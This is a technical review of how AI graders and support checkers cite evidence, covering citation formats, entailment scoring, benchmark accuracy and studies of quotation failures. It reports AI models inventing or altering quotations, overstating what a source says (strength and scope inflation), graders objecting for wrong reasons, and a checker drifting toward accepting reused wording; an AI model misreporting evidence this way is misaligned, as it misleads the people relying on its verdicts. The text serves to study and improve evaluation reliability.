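| What the reviewer must read | The quotation and its context | The whole numbered passage and its context |

The main disadvantage of citing by number is that a guessed number often matches a real message. In a transcript of 40 messages, a grader that had read nothing could cite any number from 1 to 40 and pass the check, though it would have only a one-in-40 chance of picking a particular message. To pass an exact-match test on a quotation, it would have to produce a sentence it had never read, so a correct quotation of reasonable length is good evidence that the grader took the words from the text.

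Citing by number can make a grader look more reliable than it is. For example, the grader for Russian codes of ethics produced 85 quotations that were not in the chatbots' answers. If it had cited sentence numbers instead, some of those 85 citations might have been correct, because the grader would have had to choose from real sentences. But the wrong citations would probably have pointed to real sentences too, and the researchers would have lost the warning they got from the failed quotations.

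Some software makes invalid numbers impossible. *Citation flow*, the documentation for a library that generates answers with citations, describes restricting the model to a list of permitted sentence identifiers. This is a sensible safeguard, but every citation will then point to a real sentence, even if that sentence is poor evidence for the verdict. A grader restricted in this way also needs a "no relevant passage" option, or it may have to cite an irrelevant one.

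Harder-to-guess labels restore a little of the information lost by not quoting. Suppose the software gives each of 40 messages a random three-character code made of letters and digits. There are 36³ = 46,656 possible codes, so fewer than one random guess in a thousand would match a message. A valid code would show that the grader had copied a label from the text, but it could still be the wrong message's label.

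### Asking for a number and a quotation

A grader can return both a number and a few words copied from the numbered passage. The software then searches that passage for the words, and the result determines what it should do next:

| Result | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| The passage contains the words. | Display the passage and highlight them. |
| The words are only in another passage. | Flag the number as doubtful and show both passages. |
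| The words are nowhere in the text. | Show the numbered passage and flag the quotation. |
| The number does not exist, but the words do. | Show the passage that contains the words and flag the number. |

The quotation makes a lucky guess unlikely, and the number shows which message the words come from. The number is useful when the same words occur more than once. If a user and a chatbot both write "call an ambulance", a search finds two matches, but the number identifies the one the grader meant. The software can then check that the chatbot wrote it.

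The quotation can be short because the software supplies the rest of the sentence. Five or ten words are usually enough to show whether the grader found the passage it cites, and the grader is less likely to miscopy them than a full paragraph. In a long message, they also help the reviewer find the right place.

*The LQ.AI Atlas*, the documentation for a system that cites documents to support claims, describes a similar test with character ranges. The software first checks whether the quoted text exactly matches the text at the given position. If it doesn't, the software normalizes both texts and accepts the quote if their similarity is at least 95 out of 100. If a citation fails both tests, a language model judges whether the source supports the claim.

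The similarity measure used here divides the number of changed characters by the combined length of the two strings, so the ambulance sentence with "five" instead of "fifteen" scores 96% and would still pass. The pointer limits the harm from this error as long as the software displays the original sentence instead of the grader's copy, because the reviewer will then see "fifteen".

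## Whether the quoted passage supports the verdict

A program can confirm that "Do not drive yourself to hospital" is in the chest-pain reply, but a person or a model has to judge whether the sentence supports the verdict.

Most methods for checking whether a quoted passage supports a verdict come from research on systems that answer questions and cite their sources. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on such systems and found that 75% dealt with citations but only 13% with quotations. The methods work for graders with small changes, but the accuracy figures reported for them may not apply to graders.

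### Turning a verdict into a testable statement

Much of this research starts from Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a standard that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". AIS does not measure whether the passage is correct.

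The statement has to make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" fails because "he" is unidentified. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails because it doesn't specify when. Rashkin and colleagues therefore restore the missing context before applying the test. In a conversation about Harrison's first solo album, the statement becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." They call this expanded version an explicature.

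A verdict needs the same treatment, because "met" means nothing without its criterion. Combining the two gives a complete statement:

> Criterion: Tells the user to call an ambulance if chest pain lasts longer than five minutes.
> Verdict: Met.
> Statement: The response tells the user to call an ambulance if chest pain lasts longer than five minutes.

An entailment test then checks whether the quotation, as the premise, entails the statement, as the hypothesis. If the grader quotes the fifteen-minute sentence, the quotation fails the test, because according to that sentence the user should wait longer.

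The hypothesis opens with "The response tells the user" so that it can be judged only by what the chatbot said. Without those words, it would be a piece of medical advice, which a model might accept because it agrees with the advice.

A "not met" verdict is harder to test because one quoted sentence can't show what the rest of the reply omits. But a quotation can support a narrower finding, such as that the reply gives a limit of fifteen minutes.

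### From quotation to finding, and from finding to verdict

That finding is usually in the grader's explanation. It divides the check into two links: the quotation must support the finding, and the finding must justify the verdict. Suppose three graders all quote the fifteen-minute sentence:

| Finding | Verdict | Quotation to finding | Finding to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply gives a limit of fifteen minutes. | Not met | Holds | Holds |
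| The reply gives a limit of five minutes. | Met | Fails | Holds |
| The reply gives a limit of fifteen minutes. | Met | Holds | Fails |

The second grader misread the reply, and the third misapplied the criterion. A check that compares the quotation directly with the verdict would catch both errors but couldn't tell them apart. The difference matters to a developer because repeated misapplications may mean that the criterion is badly worded.

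A program can check whether the quoted passage supports the verdict if the grader records its findings in a fixed form. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which a judge rates each passage for or against a claim before giving an overall verdict. A program then accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge rated at least one passage the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For "supported", the judge must also report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. If some passages support the claim and others contradict it, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". The program changes any verdict that breaks a rule to "not enough information".

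If a criterion has several parts, the grader can give a finding for each. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a model splits a claim into sub-claims and labels the evidence for each as supporting, refuting, insufficient or mixed. It is told to give an overall verdict of "supports" only if the evidence supports every important sub-claim and no sub-claim's evidence is refuting or mixed. The researchers' test uses the labels and ignores the model's overall verdict, which is a sensible precaution for graders too. Rules like these catch a grader that contradicts itself, but not one that misreads "fifteen" as "five" and then reasons correctly from the mistake.

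### Scoring several quotations together

A grader may offer more than one quotation for a verdict, and some may add nothing. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced two scores for this situation. They designed them for answers that cite passages, but the rules also work for verdicts. Let φ(premise, hypothesis) be 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. For a statement s:

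> recall = 1 if there is at least one quotation and φ(all quotations joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

A quotation q is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

> φ(q, s) = 0
> φ(all the other quotations joined together, s) = 1

Precision is calculated for each quotation and then averaged:

> precision of q = 1 if recall = 1 and q is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

Suppose a grader correctly marks "Warns the user against driving" as met and quotes "Do not drive yourself to hospital" and "Chest pain can have many causes" from the chest-pain reply. Together, the two sentences entail the statement that the response warns the user against driving, so recall is 1. The first sentence is enough by itself, so its precision is 1. The second doesn't support the statement by itself and isn't needed alongside the first, so it is irrelevant and its precision is 0. The average precision is 0.5.

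Quoting a repeated warning would not lower precision. If the reply also contained "Never drive with chest pain" and the grader quoted that as its second sentence, each quotation would support the statement on its own, and precision would be 1. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because readers may welcome several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

The scores handle partial support less well. If the grader quotes only "call an ambulance" for the five-minute criterion, recall and precision are both 0. The irrelevant quotation "Do not drive yourself to hospital" would get the same scores, although a reviewer could easily repair the first quotation and would have to discard the second.

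Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WebCiteS*, offer an alternative in their work on summaries of Chinese web pages. A model first splits each sentence into sub-claims. The checker then searches all the source documents for any that support the whole sentence or part of it, and compares this list with the citations:

> precision = cited documents that give support ÷ all cited documents
> recall = cited documents that give support ÷ all documents that give support

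Searching all the documents takes more work, but it shows whether the system cited the wrong one or made a claim that none of them supports. A grader that marks a criterion as met can make the same two mistakes. If another sentence in the reply supports the verdict, the grader only needs to quote that sentence instead, but if none does, the verdict is probably wrong.

### Entailment models and support checkers

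All these scores depend on φ, which an entailment model can learn to calculate from pairs of texts that people have labelled. The model reads the premise and hypothesis together and typically gives a probability for each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. For the fifteen-minute sentence and the five-minute statement, a good model might give 4% for entailment, 85% for contradiction and 11% for neutral. The program can take the most likely label or require the entailment probability to exceed a threshold. Some entailment models, including the one Gao and colleagues used, have only two labels and can't distinguish contradiction from irrelevance.

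A general language model can do the same job as a support checker. The main difference is that it follows written instructions, so a developer can tell it how to treat difficult cases. In their study of clinical answers, Zhang and colleagues instruct their checker to use the quotation as the only evidence. It may use the user's question to understand what a claim refers to, but not as support. If the quotation contradicts even one point, the verdict must be "contradicted". If two verdicts seem equally good, the checker must choose the one that gives the claim less credit.

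Since 2026, developers have also been able to use decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability but write no text. They are much cheaper than general language models and, like them, can take a developer's criteria for what counts as support.

### How accurate the checkers are

In 2023, the entailment model that Gao and colleagues used agreed with human judgments on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, and researchers usually compare newer checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a statement. The statements come mostly from summaries and answers to questions, not from graders.

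In *ThinknCheck* (2026), a model with one billion parameters reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1% on this benchmark, slightly above the 77.4% of MiniCheck, a specialist checker seven times its size. By November 2026 the best score was about 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reported 79.51% for a system that combines three models and 79.45% for the best single model, a difference too small to matter. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system.

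GauntletScore's results varied widely between datasets. It reached 90.6% on one that tests steps of reasoning but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, where the six leading single models scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. Its average score also combines two kinds of error. On average, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported statements and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its component models, used alone, accepted more of the supported statements (89.1%) but rejected fewer of the unsupported ones (66.6%).

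Suppose that 900 of a grader's 1,000 quotations support their verdicts and 100 don't. A checker with GauntletScore's average rates would flag 77 of the bad quotations, along with 163 good ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be justified. It would pass the other 760 quotations, of which 23 (3%) would be bad. The checker would therefore be useful for deciding what to review first, but too unreliable to reject verdicts automatically.

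*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) shows that two checkers with similar overall scores can differ in how often they accept unsupported statements. GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a decision model, each judged 495 statements from the same benchmark. Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and Jev's was 73.3%, but Astra accepted 14.1% of the unsupported statements and Jev accepted 23.2%. The paper calls this the false-verification rate, and it matters more than balanced accuracy if the checker's job is to catch bad evidence. Jev's advantage was its price of about five cents per thousand statements, compared with $8.93 for Astra.

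Some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the benchmark. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these examples, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine models, behind larger models it had outscored before. A score of 79.5% may therefore understate how good the best checkers are. The same study found that adding nine worked examples to the instructions improved 11 of the 12 language models tested as checkers.

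Entailment models' accuracy can also drop sharply on unfamiliar material. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a random supported statement above a random unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5. One entailment model scored 0.90 on short factual answers but 0.53 on a set of long answers, where the specialist model MiniCheck scored 0.85. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a support checker, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much and 15% of its attempts produced no valid score.

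The length of the evidence may explain part of the collapse. The long answers came with source passages of about 320 words, while the same entailment model scored 0.80 on another set of long answers with short cited passages. This is mildly encouraging for checking AI graders, whose quotations are usually short. But Ding and colleagues could not isolate the cause, and choosing the checker with the best average on other datasets worked badly, so a developer has to test candidate checkers on quotations from the grader they will check.

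### Hiding the citations and restoring them

A checker that sees a statement beside its citation may look for a reason to accept the match. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, avoid this by hiding the citations. The test has four steps:

1. A language model writes an explanation of why a claim is true or false, citing numbered evidence passages.
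2. The software chooses one passage and deletes every citation of it from the explanation.
3. An annotator reads the passage and the whole explanation, and marks each sentence that should cite the passage.
4. The software compares the marked sentences with those that originally cited it.

Precision is the share of marked sentences that originally had the citation, and recall is the share of originally cited sentences that the annotator marked. Suppose the explanation cited passage 9 in its second sentence and the annotator marks the second and third. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. Xing and colleagues combine the two in an F1 score:

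> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In an experiment on 100 political claims, human annotators gave GPT-4's explanations an average F1 of 0.63 when people had selected the evidence and 0.74 when the model had. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored around 0.5. These models are old, so the study's method is now more useful than its scores.

Xing and colleagues also had models do the annotators' job. General language models agreed with people much more closely than entailment models did, probably because they could read the whole explanation, while the entailment models read one sentence at a time. But GPT-3.5 scored GPT-4's explanations too high, giving them 0.83 where people gave 0.63.

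The same idea could test a grader. The software would show the checker a quotation and the full rubric, without saying which criterion the grader used the quotation for, and ask which criteria it concerns. For "Do not drive yourself to hospital", the checker should choose the driving criterion. If the grader had used that quotation for the ambulance criterion, the mismatch would reveal the error. The test is much worse at catching insufficient quotations, because any competent checker would match "call an ambulance" with the ambulance criterion even though the quotation omits the time limit.

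### Cases that checkers get wrong

Before relying on a checker, a developer can try it on a few difficult quotations. In each of these cases, the statement is that the response tells the user to call an ambulance if chest pain lasts longer than five minutes:

| Case | Quotation | Correct result | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial support | "call an ambulance" | Partly supported | Accepting it in full |
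| Needs context | "Yes, straight away." | Supported if the user asked whether to call an ambulance after five minutes | Rejecting it |
| Reasonable inference | "Ring 999 if chest pain lasts over five minutes." | Supported for a British user | Rejecting it because "ambulance" is missing |
| Topical overlap | "Ambulance crews often treat chest pain within five minutes." | Not supported | Accepting it because the words are similar |

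People find partial support difficult too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o and found that the two disagreed mainly about passages that supported part of a sentence. Splitting the criterion helps, as long as each condition stays with the action it limits. Splitting it into "tells the user to call an ambulance" and "mentions five minutes" would let a reply satisfy both by recommending an ambulance after fifteen minutes and a second tablet after five.

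If the checker can read the whole reply for context, it may find the missing time limit there and accept "call an ambulance" as sufficient. One solution, suggested by the instructions from Zhang and colleagues, is to let the checker use the surrounding text to work out what the quoted words mean, but not as additional evidence. "Yes, straight away" then passes, because the user's question shows what the chatbot is agreeing to. "Call an ambulance" fails, because its meaning is already clear and it contains no time limit. Alternatively, the software can rewrite the quotation to spell out what it refers to, as Rashkin and colleagues do, and show the rewritten version beside the original.

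How much inference to allow is partly a choice. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system states that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to add the times and know that these films make up the trilogy. Seo and colleagues found similar problems in their ambiguous examples, such as whether a document that gives 1000.3 supports a statement that gives 1000. A rubric's author can settle many such cases in advance by stating what background knowledge and rounding the checker should accept.

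Strict checkers tend to reject fair inferences. GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the statements from Wikipedia that the source supported, while one of its component models accepted 88%. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents examine a sample of the errors, and many of the wrong rejections involved a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with interpretations of teacher interviews. An AI judge's scores for faithfulness and correctness differed systematically from human ratings, particularly when the interpretation was not literal. Criteria such as "shows empathy" may cause the same problem, because a sentence can show empathy without naming the feeling.

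Lenient checkers make the opposite mistake. One version of the *ThinknCheck* model, trained with simple rewards for correct answers in the right format, increasingly answered "yes" when a statement reused the document's wording. Its balanced accuracy was 74.2%, nearly four points below that of the version trained to reason about the evidence. Hobbs and Hinson found that a model judging a whole news summary at once often missed a single wrong detail, such as a changed time or two sides swapped. Checking one sentence at a time caught more of these errors.

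Relaxing a strict checker will usually make it accept more passages that share a topic with the verdict but don't support it. It is better to correct specific mistakes, for example by adding the British emergency number to the instructions, and then rerun all the test cases.

### What an entailment test leaves out

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that entailment is a poor measure of citation quality even when the checker applies it correctly. A passage that entails a statement gets full marks even if a much better source was available. In their example, a system answers a question about Newton's first law by citing a science-fiction film script when it could have cited a physics book. A passage that supports only half of a statement gets no credit, even if it is the best evidence available.

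They also object to penalising sentences that don't need a citation, such as those that repeat the user's question or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences in the answer. Human annotators attributed 87.0% of the statements in their study to the retrieved sources, 9.3% to earlier parts of the response, and the rest to the user's question or the model's own knowledge.

Xu and colleagues therefore built a checker that rates citations from 1 to 5, given all the available sources, the question and the full response. On single statements, its ratings correlated with those of human annotators at 0.73, compared with 0.41 for an entailment model's recall score. Some of that gain comes from using a stronger model, since another method that also ran on GPT-4o reached 0.61. The checker also had an advantage because the annotators had rated citations by the principles on which it was built.

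The argument about source quality matters less for graders, because most of their quotations come from a single text, but the arguments about context still apply. A grader might quote "call an ambulance" instead of the complete sentence, and a checker that sees only the quotation can't suggest the full sentence or detect that the grader chose a convenient sentence and ignored another. Some verdicts, such as whether an essay has at least 500 words, follow from a calculation, and no quotation of reasonable length would entail them. For these, the record should show the calculation instead.

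### When one AI checks another

An AI that checks a grader's evidence can misread a text, just as the grader can. A third model could check the second, but the same doubt would apply to it. Defenders of support checkers can reply that the checker has a narrower task, need not see the grader's verdict, and can be tested on a human-labelled sample.

A checker reads a sentence or two, while a grader may have to search a transcript of 49,400 tokens, but a shorter text makes the judgment only slightly easier. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for source documents under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 words or more. The best grader in the study by Peng and colleagues reached 94.7% on research answers, while the best support checkers reached 79.5%. The benchmarks are too different for a direct comparison, but these figures give no reason to assume that checking evidence is easier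 than grading.

Hiding the grader's verdict should make the checker less likely to defer to it, but the wording of the question can give the verdict away. For example, asking whether the passage supports the statement "The response tells the user to call an ambulance" reveals that the grader chose "met". The software can instead show the criterion and the quotation, and ask whether the passage indicates that the response meets the criterion, indicates that it doesn't, or leaves the question open. It should also withhold the grader's explanation, because a persuasive but mistaken explanation could mislead the checker.

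Testing on a sample is the strongest part of the reply because it replaces a general argument about AI with a measured error rate. However, the sample must include enough bad quotations. In one dataset from the GauntletScore study, only 57 of 558 statements were unsupported, and the 95% interval for balanced accuracy ran from 69.8% to 83.0%. If only 5% of a grader's quotations are bad, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten bad ones. A developer can add altered and irrelevant quotations to the sample, but these may be easier to spot than the grader's own mistakes.

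When two of GauntletScore's component models both found a statement supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time. However, people had labelled 78% of all the statements as supported, so a checker that always answered "supported" would have been right 78% of the time. The two models also agreed this confidently on only a fifth of the statements.

Another problem is that a checker may make the same mistakes as the grader, even if it comes from a different company. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which are made by rival companies, label the same 160 items. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two models had a kappa of 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with human labels.

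The figures from Do Rosario and Atef support the same conclusion. They imply that Jev was wrong on 100 of the 495 statements, Astra on 107, and both on 66. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about 22. A developer who used one to check the other would have missed most of the mistakes.

Some of these shared errors may be the human annotators' mistakes. If 6.7% of the 495 labels were wrong, the rate in the examples that Seo and colleagues examined, that would be about 33 labels, enough to explain up to half of the overlap. In the TREC comparison, an independent human judge and a second model reviewed cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with the original human judge, and both sided with GPT-4o more often. When two models agree against a human label, someone needs to reread the passage before deciding who was wrong.

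If a human reviewer sees only the verdicts on which the grader and checker disagree, as many teams would arrange, the reviewer will miss mistakes that both models make. The reviewer also needs a random sample of the quotations that the checker accepted, and should read them without seeing either model's answer.

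## How often quotations are invented, altered or insufficient

The main finding of Zhang and colleagues is that most current models copy accurately but often quote too little. Their study contains one of the most detailed counts of quotation failures, but it tested models that answer clinical questions rather than models that grade. Much less is known about graders, and the clinical figures need adjusting before anyone applies them to grading.

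### Fourteen models answering clinical questions

The study used four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association, on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A language model wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in all: one asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one asking how to discuss the subject with a patient.

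All 14 models received the same guideline sections, usually about four per question. They had to answer in two or three sentences and follow each clinical claim with a short quotation copied from a named section. The answers then went through four checks:

1. A language model picks out the sentences that make a clinical claim.
2. A program checks whether a quotation follows the claim.
3. The program searches the named section for the quotation, allowing for ellipses and for differences of case and formatting.
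4. An AI judge reads the question, the claim and the genuine quotations. It decides whether the quotations support all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it.

The table shows the results for seven of the models. The percentages are shares of all the claims a model made, so a claim that fails one check also counts as a failure in every later column.

| Model | Claims | Has a quotation | Has a genuine quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
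|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

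Only three models, all of them small, had serious trouble copying quotations. The program found 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, 66.2% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 78.8% of GLM-4.7-Flash's. For each of the other eleven models, it found between 94.5% and 100%, including all 1,065 quotations from Claude Opus 5.

In the study, 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched character for character, and another 23.9% matched after formatting was normalized. The remaining 31% failed. That figure is an upper limit on how many the model invented or altered, because the program searched only the section the model had named, and a genuine sentence credited to the wrong section also failed. The study doesn't separate invented quotations from altered ones.

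Some of the quotations counted as missing in the table were in an unexpected place. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, but the program credited each citation only to the claim just before it. When the researchers let a citation count for up to five preceding claims, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with a quotation rose from 49.6% to 86.3%.

### Genuine quotations that support too little

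Across all 14 models, 7,049 claims had at least one genuine quotation. By the judge's count, the quotations fully supported 55% of these claims and were insufficient for another 43%, which they supported only partly. They gave no support to just under 2% and contradicted two claims.

Zhang and colleagues sort the 3,145 claims with partial or no support into four types:

| Type | What the model did | Claims |
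|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Added a point that the quotation doesn't mention | 2,725 (87%) |
| Strength inflation | Turned a suggestion such as "may consider" into "should" | 293 (9%) |
| Scope inflation | Applied advice for one group of patients to a wider group | 115 (4%) |
| Causal upgrade | Presented an association as a cause | 12 (under 1%) |

Claude Opus 5 added an unsupported detail when it wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks, to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose but not the starting week, so a clinician would have to open the guideline to check that.

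Graders can make the same mistakes. For example, strength inflation would occur if a chatbot wrote "you may want to call an ambulance" and the grader reported that the chatbot told the user to call one.

Long sentences were harder to support because they made more points. The quotations fully supported 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's claims under 25 words, 42.6% of those with 25 to 34 words, and 28.1% of longer ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 81.0%, 76.4% and 72.1%.

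Claude Opus 5 also wrote more long sentences. About 52% of its quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But sentence length explains less than a fifth of the gap between the two models' success rates, which were 38% for Claude Opus 5 and 77% for GPT-5.4. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, its overall rate would have risen only to about 45%. These rates leave out claims without a genuine quotation, so they are slightly higher than those in the first table.

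### How far to trust the support figures

The support figures depend on an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was also one of the 14 models under test. Two of the study's authors checked it by labelling 70 claims without seeing its decisions. One author's labels matched the judge's on 91.4% of the claims (kappa 0.86), and the other's matched on 88.6% (kappa 0.81). Agreement between the two authors was similar (kappa 0.85).

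In every disagreement, the judge was stricter than the human annotators. It rated 30 of the 70 claims as partly supported, and the annotators considered four or five of those fully supported. If the same proportion held for Claude Opus 5, its result would rise from 37% to about 46%. This estimate is rough, since it relies on a small sample of claims from several models, but it suggests that the published figure is somewhat low.

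Two other AI judges gave similar results. Among Claude Opus 5's claims with a genuine quotation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 37.8% fully supported, GPT-5 mini 38.9% and Grok 4.3 29.6%. For GPT-5.4's claims, the figures were 76.9%, 76.3% and 64.1% respectively. The rate depends on the judge, but all three found full support far more often for GPT-5.4's claims.

### Finding the missing evidence

A claim that its quotation doesn't fully support may still be supported elsewhere in the source. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the partly supported claims that contained an unsupported addition. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search the guideline sections given to the answering model for support, then used a program to confirm that the passages it returned were genuine.

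The search found evidence for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 claims of this kind. Adding these to the 244 claims that already had full support raises its share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. GPT-5.4's share rose from 75.6% to 92.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5's reached only 38.6%, because most of its claims had failed an earlier check and were not part of the search.

These higher figures depend more on one model's judgments. The program confirmed the wording of the new passages, but the study doesn't describe a second check of whether they supported the claims. Still, most of the weak quotations seem to have been poorly chosen from a source that did contain the evidence.

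A grading system could run a similar search when a quotation is insufficient. It should also look for evidence against the verdict, because a model asked only for support may find plausible support for a wrong verdict.

Better instructions can prevent some of these failures. The original prompt asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a passage that supports every point the claim makes, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The share of claims fully supported by their quotations rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. The average quotation became about 27% longer.

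Part of that improvement is probably chance. The researchers ran the original prompt three times, and Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%. They compared the new prompt with the first run, which was Claude Opus 5's lowest score. Measured against the average of the three runs, Claude Opus 5 gained about 13 points instead of 17, and GPT-5.4 gained about 10 instead of 13.

With the new wording, Gemini 3.6 Flash gained only one point, and GPT-4.1 mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because it attached quotations to fewer of its claims.

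### What researchers have measured on graders

Few comparable figures exist for graders. The clearest comes from Anichkov and colleagues, who found that 6.3% of their grader's 1,343 quotations did not occur in the chatbots' answers. Their grader copied less accurately than most of the models in the clinical study, but much more accurately than Claude Haiku 4.5. The figure covers one grader on one task, and it measures only whether the quoted words exist, not whether they support the verdicts.

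There seems to be no equivalent figure for essay scoring. Hong and colleagues come close, because their grader must return verbatim quotations with sentence numbers, which a program then checks. Their design also requires a minimum fraction of evidence items to pass. But their main results report how well the scores agree with human scores, not what fraction passed.

When they removed the evidence step, agreement with human scores on student essays fell from 0.708 to 0.683, measured by a form of kappa. It also fell by 0.02 to 0.05 on the other three datasets. This suggests that requiring evidence helps a little, but each drop is small compared with the statistical uncertainty in the results. They removed the request for quotations and the check on them together, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

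Audits of AI graders have focused on scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines how severely AI graders mark essays, how consistent they are, and whether an overall impression affects their separate marks. Scores from two graders correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

In law, too, evaluations of AI graders evidently do not yet routinely report how often quotations fail. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) compares 19 evaluations of automatic graders for legal answers. It records how well each grader agreed with human or other AI graders, but not how often quotations were invented, altered or insufficient, though some of the 19 studies may have measured this.

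Nagl recommends that graders quote the passage that earns each credit and that a program check the quotation. If the check fails, the system should run the grader again, decline to give a verdict or refer the case to the examiner. It should never deduct points, because the grader, not the student, made the error.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), a study of AI systems that search the web, applies a stricter rule. An AI grader helps check whether cited pages agree with the systems' answers, but it can only pass citations, and it must quote words from the page to do so. A person makes every adverse decision that requires judgment. This protects the systems from being wrongly marked down by the grader, though the grader could still pass a bad citation based on a quotation that looks adequate but isn't.

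### Objecting for the right reason

A grader can reject a bad answer for an irrelevant reason and still be marked correct if only its verdict is scored. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, measured how often this happens. They scored reasons instead of quotations, but checking whether a reason supports a verdict is similar to checking whether a quotation does.

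The graders in this study check whether an answer cites a document that was in force on a given date. The documents are internet standards, whose publisher keeps a reliable record of which ones have replaced others. A faulty answer cites a standard that a newer one had already replaced by that date. The grader chooses its objections from a fixed list, which includes "replaced", "not yet published" and "content error". It gets credit only if it names the cited document and gives "replaced" as the reason.

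In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to all 24 faulty answers when it could see only the citation, but it gave the right reason for 11 of them (46%).

In the main study, the graders also saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and the new document. Gemini objected to 43 of 48 faulty answers and gave the right reason every time. Its wrong reasons in the pilot therefore probably came from having too little evidence, and a quotation check on the pilot might have revealed the problem.

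With the same evidence, Gemini still raised irrelevant objections to 22 of 48 answers that correctly cited the newer document. None of these objections concerned whether that document was in force. Shah and colleagues suspect this was partly because each question used the old document's title.

A grader can give the right reason without checking properly. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly identified 42 of 48 replaced documents. But it also wrongly objected on dates to 43 of 48 answers that cited an old document for a date when it was still in force. A reviewer who read only its correct objections would have found nothing wrong. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced the false objections from 43 to five.

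### When the reference material is wrong

Shah and colleagues also gave the graders an amendment record, a list of which documents had replaced others, with half of its entries deleted. Where an entry was missing, the record described the old document as "in force". The graders still had evidence of the replacement, because they could see the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. The table shows how many of the 24 affected faults each grader caught.

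| Grader | Without the record | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The graders made no comment on most of the faults they missed, including all 23 that Gemini missed. This may be partly because the list of objections had no entry for a conflict between the record and the documents. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, but the other graders rarely or never used it.

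Requiring a quotation for every pass would not have solved this problem. The grader could have defended its wrong verdict by quoting the line that described the document as "in force". That quotation would have passed both checks, because the words were in the record and supported the verdict. To catch the mistake, a check would have to compare that line with the other evidence.

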